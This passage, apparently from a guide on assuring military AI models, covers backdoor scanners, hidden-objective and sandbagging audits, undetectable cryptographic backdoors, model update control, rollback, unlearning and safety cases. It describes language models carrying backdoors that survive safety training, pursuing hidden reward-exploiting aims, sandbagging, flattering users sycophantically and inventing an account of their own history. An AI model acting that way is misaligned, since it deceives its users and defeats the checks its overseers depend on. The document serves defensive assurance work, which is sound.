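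Next it puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger should have three effects. The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the question, its next words become more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one. The scanner measures predictability by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of each possible next token. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, $H$ is about 6.9, and if the model is certain, $H$ is zero. The scanner combines the three measurements, keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

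The researchers planted most of the test backdoors themselves, in models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed hostile reply, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It missed the others because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. In one group of 12 models, the scanner detected all 12, while a rival method, ICLScan, detected only 4, even when the researchers gave it the exact planted reply.

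The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. If its true false alarm rate were 21%, it would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time, since $0.79^{13} \approx 0.05$.

Many backdoors respond to inexact triggers, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative trigger words could elicit the harmful reply. Not all backdoors do this, however. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a different search on one of the public models that Microsoft's scanner had caught. The search produced phrases that would make an analyst suspicious, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues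 acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

They describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the search, but the final check used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model give slightly worse military advice would need a third measure, which somebody would have to devise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't check models available only through a hosted service, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images. The scanner would therefore be no help with the vehicle detector.

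### Auditors looking for a planted objective

A developer can also train a model to pursue a hidden aim that needs no trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems that developers use during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded by studying the model's behaviour, its internal features and its training data. The fourth team, which had only an ordinary customer's access, failed.

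The exercise covered one model and one objective, so it doesn't give a detection rate. It does suggest that auditors benefit from access to both the training data and the weights, but buyers of commercial chatbots seldom have either.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a less encouraging result. A model is sandbagging when it performs worse in tests than it is able to. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones did. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

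### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so better detectors will not find every backdoor.

The simpler of two constructions uses a digital signature, like those on model files. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the fine detail of an input. The altered model checks the signature and changes its answer only if it is valid. A tester without the private key could query the model for years without setting off the backdoor, though an engineer with the weights might notice the checking mechanism. The second construction applies to certain models that take random measurements of each input and learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with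 the random numbers. Even a tester who has the weights and the training data can't distinguish the resulting model from one built without tampering.

The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Nobody has proved this, but ordinary digital signatures rest on assumptions of the same kind, so a force that trusts signed files can't easily dismiss the result. "Undetectable" means that no feasible amount of computing would find the backdoor.

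The proof shows that no test can certify every model as clean, but not that typical backdoors are this hard to detect. The second construction doesn't apply to models like the vehicle detector. It also requires the contractor to control the random numbers used in training, so the contractor couldn't use it if the force supplied them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the result further. If the labelling subcontractor can influence the model only through the labels it supplies, the training program has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with the weights and an equally large set of such examples could run the same program and learn the rule just as accurately, so the attacker could not plant a rule too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor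 that worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

Before an attack, though, the defender seldom has examples known to contain the trigger. Even if the force holds the whole training set, the 300 poisoned images are unmarked among the rest. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who can edit the weights directly, as the contractor can but the labelling firm can't.

### What an alarm is worth

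A detector's alarm has to be weighed against how rare backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of models have one, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector catches 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

About 85% of the alarms are therefore false, even though the detector sounds accurate. If Microsoft's scanner had a false alarm rate of 21%, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct at this starting probability. This is why it is important to test on many more clean models.

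Provenance can change the starting probability. A model from an anonymous uploader, with nothing under lineage, deserves more suspicion than one whose labellers are known and whose fine-tuning run the force has repeated. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the figures in this table are only illustrative:

| Probability before the scan | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (well-documented model) | 1.8% | 0.01% |
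| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% (unknown origin) | 67% | 1.2% |

Even after a clean scan, the undocumented model is about as suspect as an average model that hasn't been scanned, so the records matter as much here as the detector.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by $0.90/0.05 = 18$, so two independent alarms would raise the probability from 1% to about 77%. But the same natural shortcut may well fool both detectors. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

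Some false alarms come from harmless conditional behaviour. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a model answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". The mechanism may be much like a backdoor's, but the behaviour is what the user wants. The post concludes that defenders can't find a good backdoor unless they know the attacker's aim. Microsoft's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for simple backdoors. Someone still has to judge whether a reconstructed trigger does any harm.

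The force can also check an alarm against the training data. If the detector reconstructs something like a blue diamond, the force can search its 200,000 images for that shape. Finding 300 tanks with blue diamonds, all labelled "civilian lorry", would be strong evidence of a backdoor, and the source register would show who labelled them. The force can't search the base model's training data this way.

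### Removing a backdoor

Once the force knows the trigger, it can try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model. It would put the diamond on images of many vehicles, label them all correctly and fine-tune the detector until the diamond no longer affects its output. If it doesn't know the trigger, it can fine-tune on clean images and hope that the backdoor fades.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that backdoors in language models could survive the usual kinds of safety training. Training on deliberately provocative prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the backdoor better. Targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method, disturbs a model's internal activations during training and doesn't require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*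 reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, but gives no general guarantee.

Pruning removes hidden units instead. The tester runs clean images through the model and deletes units that barely activate, because some may respond only to the trigger. Those units might also be needed for rare but genuine cases, such as vehicles in snow, so the force should repeat its group tests afterwards. Finding the right parts to remove is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

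TrojAI's teams tested both retraining and pruning. Reese and colleagues call two retraining methods promising, Selective Amnesia and one based on "neural collapse", because both reduced the backdoor's success without much loss of ordinary accuracy. But they still consider complete removal unsolved, since a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

If the force puts the diamond on 300 new images of tanks and the repaired detector gets them all right, the force can be 95% confident that this trigger now works less than 1% of the time. The test does not check for other triggers, and some models in TrojAI's language-model round had several, so a detector that passes may still have a backdoor.

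For the vehicle detector, it would usually be better to delete the poisoned images, recheck the labeller's other work and repeat the fine-tuning from the original base model. The new detector would then be trained without the diamond. If the fault came from the base model, the contractor would need a different base model.

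## Recording, approving and reversing updates

Retraining a detector to repair it produces a new model, and the force can't rely on the old model's test results. The same is true after much smaller changes, including some that don't alter any weights.

### Changes that can alter behaviour

| Change | Example | Does the hash of the weights file change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Contractor retrains the detector | Yes |
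| Fine-tuning data | Contractor corrects 300 labels | Only after retraining |
| System prompt or settings | Engineer raises the confidence setting from 0.5 to 0.6 | No |
| Filters | Chatbot supplier blocks questions about explosives | No |
| Retrieval sources | Clerk edits a manual that the chatbot searches before answering | No |
| Compression | Engineer stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, so that the detector fits on a drone | Yes |
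| Software libraries | New version of an image library resizes pictures slightly differently | No |
| Hardware | Force moves the detector to another make of processor | No |

A force that recorded only the hash of the weights would miss five of these eight kinds of change. Tiny numerical differences can matter near a detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives a vehicle a confidence of 0.503 on one processor but 0.498 on another, the vehicle disappears from the analyst's screen on the second processor.

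The force can't avoid the risks of updates by freezing all its software and models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep libraries up to date with security patches. It also recommends compressing or fine-tuning models before use, because this can disrupt malware hidden in the weights, but warns that doing so often reduces performance.

### The update record

Suppose version 1.0 of the detector is in service and the contractor offers version 1.1, retrained with 8,000 more winter images. The force's record of the update could have these fields:

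| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, replacing 1.0 |
| What changed | 8,000 winter images added; weights retrained from the same base model; code and settings unchanged |
| Reason | Version 1.0 misses vehicles in snow |
| Hashes | Every file in the package, before and after |
| Data | Images 1.1 and labels 1.1 |
| People | Who asked for the change, who made it and who approved it |
| Tests | Version of the test set, results for each group, and every new failure |
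| Installation | Each ground station and drone, with date and time |
| Way back | Complete 1.0 package in offline storage; two hours to restore |

For system prompts, filters and settings, the record should contain the full old and new versions, since a note such as "prompt improved" would not show an investigator what changed. If an AI tool wrote some of the code that prepares the images, the record should also name that tool. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 DoD has required software teams to record such models, their versions and significant datasets.

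The update history is the series of these records. It lets the force work out which version produced a given report, which it can't do from a list of the versions now in use.

### From the supplier's notice to the model registry

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a model registry of exact versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved, and says that each new version should go through the same process before use. For the detector, the stages could be:

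1. The contractor gives notice of the change and supplies its part of the update record.
2. The force decides which tests the change needs.
3. Engineers check the signature, hashes and bill of materials on an isolated machine.
4. Testers compare the new version with the old one and check the error limit for each group.
5. Someone who didn't make the change approves or rejects it.
6. The approver adds the hashes of the whole package to the registry, with any restrictions on use.
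7. The force installs the version at two of its 20 ground stations for a week, then at the rest.

Step 1 depends on the contractor recognising that a change needs notice. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) reports that US contracting officers and evaluators are asking whether a version update after contract award is ordinary maintenance or a modification outside the contract's scope.

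The software on each ground station should refuse to load any package whose hashes are not on the approved list, because a registry is of little use if staff can ignore it. The Australian guidance points out that a comparison with reference data is invalid if somebody has poisoned that data too, so the force should also hash and sign its set of test images and keep it away from the contractor.

### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

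On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change, which bypassed xAI's review process, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

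By this account, nobody retrained the model, so its weights would have passed a hash check while it gave these answers. xAI had an approval process, but at least one person could change the live prompt without going through it. A technical control, such as a server that loads only prompts signed by a reviewer, would have been stronger.

xAI's statement gives the time of the change but not the wording, the person responsible or the time xAI removed it. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" had done it. That answer isn't evidence, because a chatbot can generate a plausible story about its own history without access to any log.

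xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor answers around the clock. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. xAI does publish Grok's prompts, but the published history has been incomplete. In July 2025, after Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt, which it quoted. The software developer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the published history. He attributed the problem to xAI updating the collection by hand and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it is deployed. A force should also record its own updates automatically, since people will sometimes forget to enter them by hand.

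DoD added Grok for Government to GenAI.mil in August 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists market research for procurement staff and supply chain management among the product's intended uses. Grok for Government is separate from the Grok bot on X, so the 2025 incidents don't show that its prompts are poorly controlled. But they are a good reason for DoD to ask who can edit those prompts and whether DoD gets a copy of every change. DoD can't learn either from the product's accreditation for sensitive data.

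### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was different, because the company had approved the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

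The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

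By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear from live use. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this quickly because it still had a working earlier version. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. A customer who noticed different answers that weekend would have had trouble finding the cause.

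A military staff assistant with the same fault might agree too readily with a commander's plan, and a test of factual accuracy probably wouldn't detect it. The force should therefore test combined changes together, even if the supplier has tested each one separately. It should also record testers' doubts alongside the scores and require the approver to answer those doubts in writing. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when its measurements look good.

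### Local copies and hosted models

How much a force can control updates depends on where the model runs. "Pinning" a model means using one exact version until the customer chooses another.

| | Pinned copy held by the force | Pinned version on the supplier's servers | Supplier's latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The force | The supplier, in breach of its promise | The supplier, at any time |
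| How the force can detect a change | Compare hashes | Repeat a fixed set of questions | Repeat a fixed set of questions |
| Way back | Reinstall the old package | Available until the supplier retires the version | Only if the supplier offers one |
| Main drawback | The force must provide the computers and install security patches | Prompts and filters may change even if the weights don't | Earlier test results may stop applying without warning |

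Repeating questions works well for broad changes. If an update alters 2% of answers, the chance that at least one of 150 randomly chosen questions reveals it is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

Hosted models often give different answers to the same question, so the force first has to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. It also needs questions on the subjects that matter most to it. Anyone reading Grok's replies in May 2025 could see that something was wrong, but a prompt that affected only advice about one country might not change any of the answers to a set of 150 general questions.

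A locally held copy is the obvious choice for a vehicle detector on a drone. With an office chatbot, the supplier's stronger models and faster security fixes may be worth the loss of control, provided the supplier gives notice of updates and keeps the previous version available long enough to test the new one. Some forces can combine the advantages by having the supplier install a hosted product on an isolated network, where the supplier can't change the model from outside.

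### A regression test on 2,000 images

A regression test checks whether an update has broken anything that used to work. The force runs both versions of the detector on the same 2,000 images. Version 1.0 gets 1,840 right. Version 1.1 corrects 90 of its 160 mistakes but makes 60 new ones. It therefore gets 1,870 right, and accuracy rises from 92% to 93.5%.

As with the paired images of dusk and noon, only the 150 images on which one version was right and the other wrong can show whether chance explains the difference. The test (McNemar's test) gives

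$$\chi^2 = \frac{(90-60)^2}{90+60} = \frac{900}{150} = 6.0$$

If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time ($p \approx 0.014$). Version 1.1 is therefore very probably better overall on images like these. But 40 of its 60 new failures are on civilian buses, a type on which it corrected only five old mistakes:

| | Images | 1.0 correct | 1.1 correct |
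|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian buses | 250 | 235 (94.0%) | 200 (80.0%) |
| All other vehicles | 1,750 | 1,605 (91.7%) | 1,670 (95.4%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,840 (92.0%) | 1,870 (93.5%) |

For buses alone, the same test gives $35^2/45 \approx 27$, and a value this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries. The update made the detector worse at recognising buses and better at almost everything else.

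The force shouldn't release version 1.1 for general use, because buses are now well below the 90% minimum it set for every vehicle type before the test. If the force waived that minimum because the overall result looked good, there would be little point in setting one for each vehicle type.

The arithmetic supports the same decision if mistakes about buses are more serious than others. Suppose a mistake about a bus counts $w$ times as much as any other mistake. Version 1.1 makes 35 more mistakes about buses and 65 fewer about other vehicles, so it does more harm than good if

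$$35w > 65, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 1.86$$

Few commanders would set $w$ as low as 2 if the detector is labelling buses full of civilians as military lorries. Buses make up 12.5% of the test images, but in a city where they made up more than about 21% of the traffic, version 1.1 would be less accurate overall as well.

The force could still approve version 1.1 for a task that doesn't depend on vehicle type, such as counting all the vehicles on a road, and record that restriction in the registry. It might also accept the new version temporarily if version 1.0 had a worse fault, such as a backdoor that an enemy was known to be using. Otherwise it should keep version 1.0 and ask the contractor to find the cause. The contractor can start with the 8,000 winter images, the only change declared in the update record. The labellers may have confused snow-covered buses with lorries.

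The force should describe the failures to the contractor without handing over the 40 test images. If the contractor trained on those images, version 1.2 could pass the test by memorising them and still fail on other buses.

### How quickly to update

DoD wants updates much faster than most armed forces are used to. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) directed its AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. By comparison, Microsoft once took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its isolated cloud for top secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

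Armed forces have strong military reasons to approve updates quickly. An enemy can change its camouflage or use new decoys within weeks, and an old model may have faults that attackers have already learned to exploit. If a force's drones see 10,000 vehicles a day, a two-week delay to a sound update that would raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points leads to about 2,100 avoidable mistakes.

The strategy goes further and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" should be eliminated. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing rules are among the obstacles. The strategy doesn't tell units to skip tests, but a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement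 that isn't in statute, including a re-testing rule that exists only as department policy.

DoD doesn't appear to have published figures on whether it meets the 30-day target, but its recent projects suggest that even urgent changes take longer. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August. DoD had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products about six months earlier, Vincent reported, and in September it was still moving the last of its classified work. Neither example measures testing time, because contracts, accreditation and integration also cause delays. Installing a new supplier's product is also a bigger job than updating one already in use.

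Testing one update of the vehicle detector might take two weeks, which fits within 30 days. Running 2,000 images takes minutes, and two people could examine the 150 changed results in a day. The rest of the time would go to a week of limited use and a few days for questions to the contractor. Testing every update is harder because there can be so many. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a team that spent two weeks on each update could keep up with five suppliers but would have no time for other work.

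More testing before release doesn't always make an update safer. OpenAI's tests would probably have missed the sycophancy however often the company repeated them, because none measured it, whereas two days of live use exposed it. Limited release and quick rollback can therefore make faster updates safer. DoD's strategy helps in one respect, because it requires systems with parts that can be replaced quickly, which should also make it easier to restore an old model.

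But limited release works only if somebody monitors the results, so a programme that plans to catch faults this way should know who will do it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October survey in which the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, asked one official from each of ten DoD AI projects about the department's guidelines, which encourage monitoring. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey included only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

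### Different tests for different changes

A force can save time by giving small changes shorter tests, as regulators of medical devices do when they approve some kinds of change in advance. For the detector and an office chatbot, the tiers might be:

| Tier | Typical changes | Tests before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect on answers expected | Security patch to a library; replacement processor of the same model | Confirm that both versions give the same results on the 2,000 cases | Duty engineer |
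| 2. Limited effect expected | New confidence setting; added manuals for the chatbot to search; reworded prompt or filter | Regression test, with limits for every group | Head of testing |
| 3. Changed weights or a new type of processor | Retraining; compression | Tier 2 tests, paired tests, a search for backdoors and a week of limited use | Officer responsible for the mission |
| 4. New origin | Different base model or supplier | Everything the force did for the original purchase | Same officer, after a provenance check |

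A change should move up a tier if its effects are larger than expected. A library patch that is supposed to leave the detector's results unchanged, but alters 12 of the 2,000, is no longer a tier 1 change. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, because a few words in a system prompt can alter every answer a chatbot gives.

Suppliers may split one big change into several small ones, deliberately or not. Five updates that each lower the score on buses by half a point might all pass, although the total drop is 2.5 points. The force should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed the full tests, as well as with the version it replaces.

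In an emergency, engineers should not need permission to restore any version that is still approved in the registry, since the force has already tested it. The force could release an urgent security patch after the tier 1 test and complete the remaining tests within a fixed number of days.

### Tracing a bad batch of images

Suppose the force learns that one camera operator altered the 4,000 images he supplied to the commercial seller. The source register shows which of the 60,000 purchased images came from him. The force has to find every model his images could have affected.

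It starts with the 4,000 images and uses the lineage records to list everything made from them. Then it lists everything made from those items, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In the invented case, it finds five models:

| Model | Link to the 4,000 images | Are the images in its training list? |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1.0 | Trained on them | Yes |
| Detector 1.1 | Trained on them and the winter images | Yes |
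| Compressed detector 1.0 | Made from detector 1.0 for use on drones | No, because it had no training of its own |
| Damage assessor | Fine-tuned from detector 1.0 on other images | No |
| Convoy counter | Trained from a different base model on labels that detector 1.0 produced | No |

A search of the training lists alone would find only two of the five. The convoy counter is the easiest to miss because it was trained on none of the suspect images and uses none of the detector's weights. It could still have learned detector 1.0's mistakes from its training labels, and the force can find this link only if someone recorded which model produced those labels.

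A link doesn't prove that a model is faulty. The force should suspend the linked models in the most dangerous roles first and test them for whatever the operator seems to have changed. It should also check whether the test set contains any of his images, because if it does, earlier results from that set would need recalculating. It can use the installation entries in the update records to find each drone and ground station that runs an affected version.

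### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

Rollback restores an earlier version and is usually the quickest remedy for a faulty update. The force has to keep the whole earlier package, because old weights may not work properly with new image-preprocessing code. Drones on operations may have to return to base before engineers can roll them back. Rollback also restores the earlier version's faults, including any security holes that later updates closed.

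Rollback fails in the invented case because the suspect images were already in the data for version 1.0, so the force has no earlier clean detector. It could have analysts examine the imagery themselves again until it has a replacement, and should plan for this before the first version goes into service.

Retraining means removing the 4,000 images and fine-tuning the base model again on the remaining 196,000. This completely removes the direct influence of the deleted images, so it is the standard for judging other methods. It is practical for the detector, but the contractor would then have to remake or retrain the other affected models, and the convoy counter would need new labels first. Each new model is a tier 3 change and needs the full tests, partly because removing the images may have left a gap in coverage.

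Contractors can plan ahead so that deleting training data requires less retraining. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining on two fairly simple datasets, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task. Accuracy can suffer because each model learns from less data.

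With this method, the amount of retraining depends heavily on how the data is arranged. If the contractor spread the 200,000 images at random over 20 shards, each shard would contain about 200 of the operator's 4,000, and the contractor would have to retrain all 20 models. If it kept each supplier's images together, it might have to retrain only one.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model without retraining it from the start. A simple version reverses the training step for the unwanted examples:

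$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{batch}}}{\partial w}$$

Here $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on the unwanted images. The plus sign replaces the minus sign used in training, so each step makes the model worse on those images. Too many steps would damage the rest of what the model has learned, so developers usually alternate them with ordinary training on good data. These steps don't retrace the original training, because every later step in that training started from weights that the bad images had already affected. The model may learn to give different answers on the 4,000 images while keeping the false rule it learned from them.

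In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of the types of poisoning they tried, even with fairly generous computing time. The researchers gave each method an exact list of the poisoned examples, which a real force might not have.

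Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied that harder case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). When they identified only part of the manipulated data, most methods failed, and so did retraining without the identified part, because the remaining bad examples reintroduced the fault. One unlearning method had limited success with only a small share of the bad examples identified. Retraining therefore depends on an accurate source register. If the operator also sold pictures under another name, a detector retrained without his 4,000 images could still be faulty.

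Compressing a model may also reverse unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models that had been trained to forget certain texts. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each. The study did not test backdoors, but it gives the force good reason to repeat its tests on the compressed model that will fly on the drone.

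Retraining is clearly the better choice for the detector. Unlearning makes more sense as a stopgap for a model that would cost millions to retrain, and the force should keep such a model under restrictions. Only the supplier can retrain a hosted commercial model or apply unlearning to it.

Replacing the models doesn't correct the reports they already produced. If detector 1.0 was in service from 3 March to 20 June, the force can use the update history to find the reports from those dates and have analysts recheck any that depended on the affected vehicle types. The force should also mark the faulty versions as withdrawn in the registry, so that nobody can restore them by mistake, and keep isolated copies for the investigation.

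## Turning the records into a safety case

Suppose the contractor deletes the camera operator's 4,000 images and retrains the detector on the remaining 196,000. The force then has a source register, a bill of materials, signed records, test results and an update history for the new version, 2.0. These could run to thousands of pages and still not justify putting version 2.0 into service.

A safety case provides the reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The writer starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a document or test result can support each of them. For the detector, the broad claim might be that version 2.0 is acceptably safe for pointing out vehicles in drone imagery to an analyst, who then decides what they are. The narrower claims might be these:

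| Claim | Main evidence | A change that reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The force has set the right error limits | Analysis of what could go wrong on the mission | Flying over a city instead of farmland |
| The data are good enough | Source register and screening results | New winter images |
| The contractor trained the model on these data and nothing else | Signed records of each step, or a repeated training run | Any retraining |
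| The model stays within the limits | Group tests, paired tests and backdoor search | Retraining, or a new image library |
| Every drone runs the version that the force tested | Model registry and update history | Any installation |

A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk, but the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The force should therefore pay somebody outside the project to look for flaws in the argument.

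### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for writing a safety case for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's pedestrian emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

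The early stages turn hazards into measurable limits. These should reflect the harm each mistake could do, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. The data stage then has four steps:

1. Write down what the data must be like, and justify why data like that would make a safe model possible.
2. Produce the datasets, and log the decisions made in collecting, processing and extending them.
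3. Check the datasets against the requirements, and justify any shortfall.
4. Join the results into an argument.

The requirements cover four properties of the data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevance means the data match the conditions of use, so pictures taken from the ground would be a poor match for a drone. Completeness means they cover the range of those conditions. Accuracy includes whether the labels are correct. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers changed how the same three specialists settled on each label. Balance refers to the number of examples of each kind. One model for detecting kidney failure had excellent results, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men.

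The source register records that the contractor used 20,000 synthetic images, while the generation log records why the contractor thought they were realistic enough to use. An outsider needs that reasoning to challenge the decision.

AMLAS requires three separate datasets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and test it on the second. A different team collects the third, the verification data, and looks for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers must not see details of this set, for the same reason that the contractor shouldn't get the bus images that version 1.1 misread.

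Full coverage is rarely possible. In one of the guidance's examples, a system must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

combinations. The developer has to find the empty ones and explain why they don't make the model unsafe.

The final argument's main claim is that the data are sufficient. It is supported by the claims that the requirements are the right ones and that the data meet them. Both are necessary, because a dataset could meet every listed requirement even if the list left out an important condition, such as snow. Even then, Hawkins and colleagues say only that good data make a safe model possible, so the model still has to be tested in the later stages.

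### The data argument for version 2.0

The four properties don't include where the data came from, so the force adds origin as a fifth. Its results might look like this:

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image shows vehicles from a drone's height and angle | Met |
| Completeness | At least 300 images of each vehicle type in snow | Not met: 110 images of buses |
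| Accuracy | A second firm disputes no more than 2% of labels in a random tenth | Met: 1.4% |
| Balance | Each of the six types makes up at least 10% of the vehicles | Met: the rarest makes up 12% |
| Origin | A named source and labeller for every image | Met for the 196,000 images; unknown for the base model's data |

The detector cannot be released because there are too few images of buses in snow to trust it. There were 430 before the camera operator's fraud came to light, but 320 of them were his. Deleting those removed the suspect data but left only 110 images.

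AMLAS would let the contractor justify the shortfall, but it is hard to see how. Mistaking a civilian bus for a military lorry is one of the main hazards in the case, and version 1.1 had already become worse at recognising buses. Tests don't solve the problem either. If the verification data contain 25 buses in snow and the detector gets them all right, the $3/n$ rule still allows an error rate of

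$$\frac{3}{25} = 12\%$$

which exceeds the 10% that the force permits for any vehicle type.

The 8,000 winter images bought for version 1.1 may contain enough buses, but the contractor left them out of version 2.0 because their bus labels are in doubt. Someone would have to recheck those labels before the images could be used. Until then, the force could limit the main claim to flights over ground without snow and record that restriction in the model registry. The case for summer use would then no longer depend on the missing images.

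The base model is a harder problem because the force can't collect the missing facts about it. The force has to list as an assumption that the base model's data is sound, and put that assumption where the officer approving the release will see it.

### Aviation, medicine and road vehicles

The European Union's aviation safety agency suggests in a conference paper that authorities ask for similar evidence of how developers selected, labelled and protected their data, and of whether the data are representative (EASA, 2026). The agency wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. It doesn't accept AI as a reason for lowering safety expectations.

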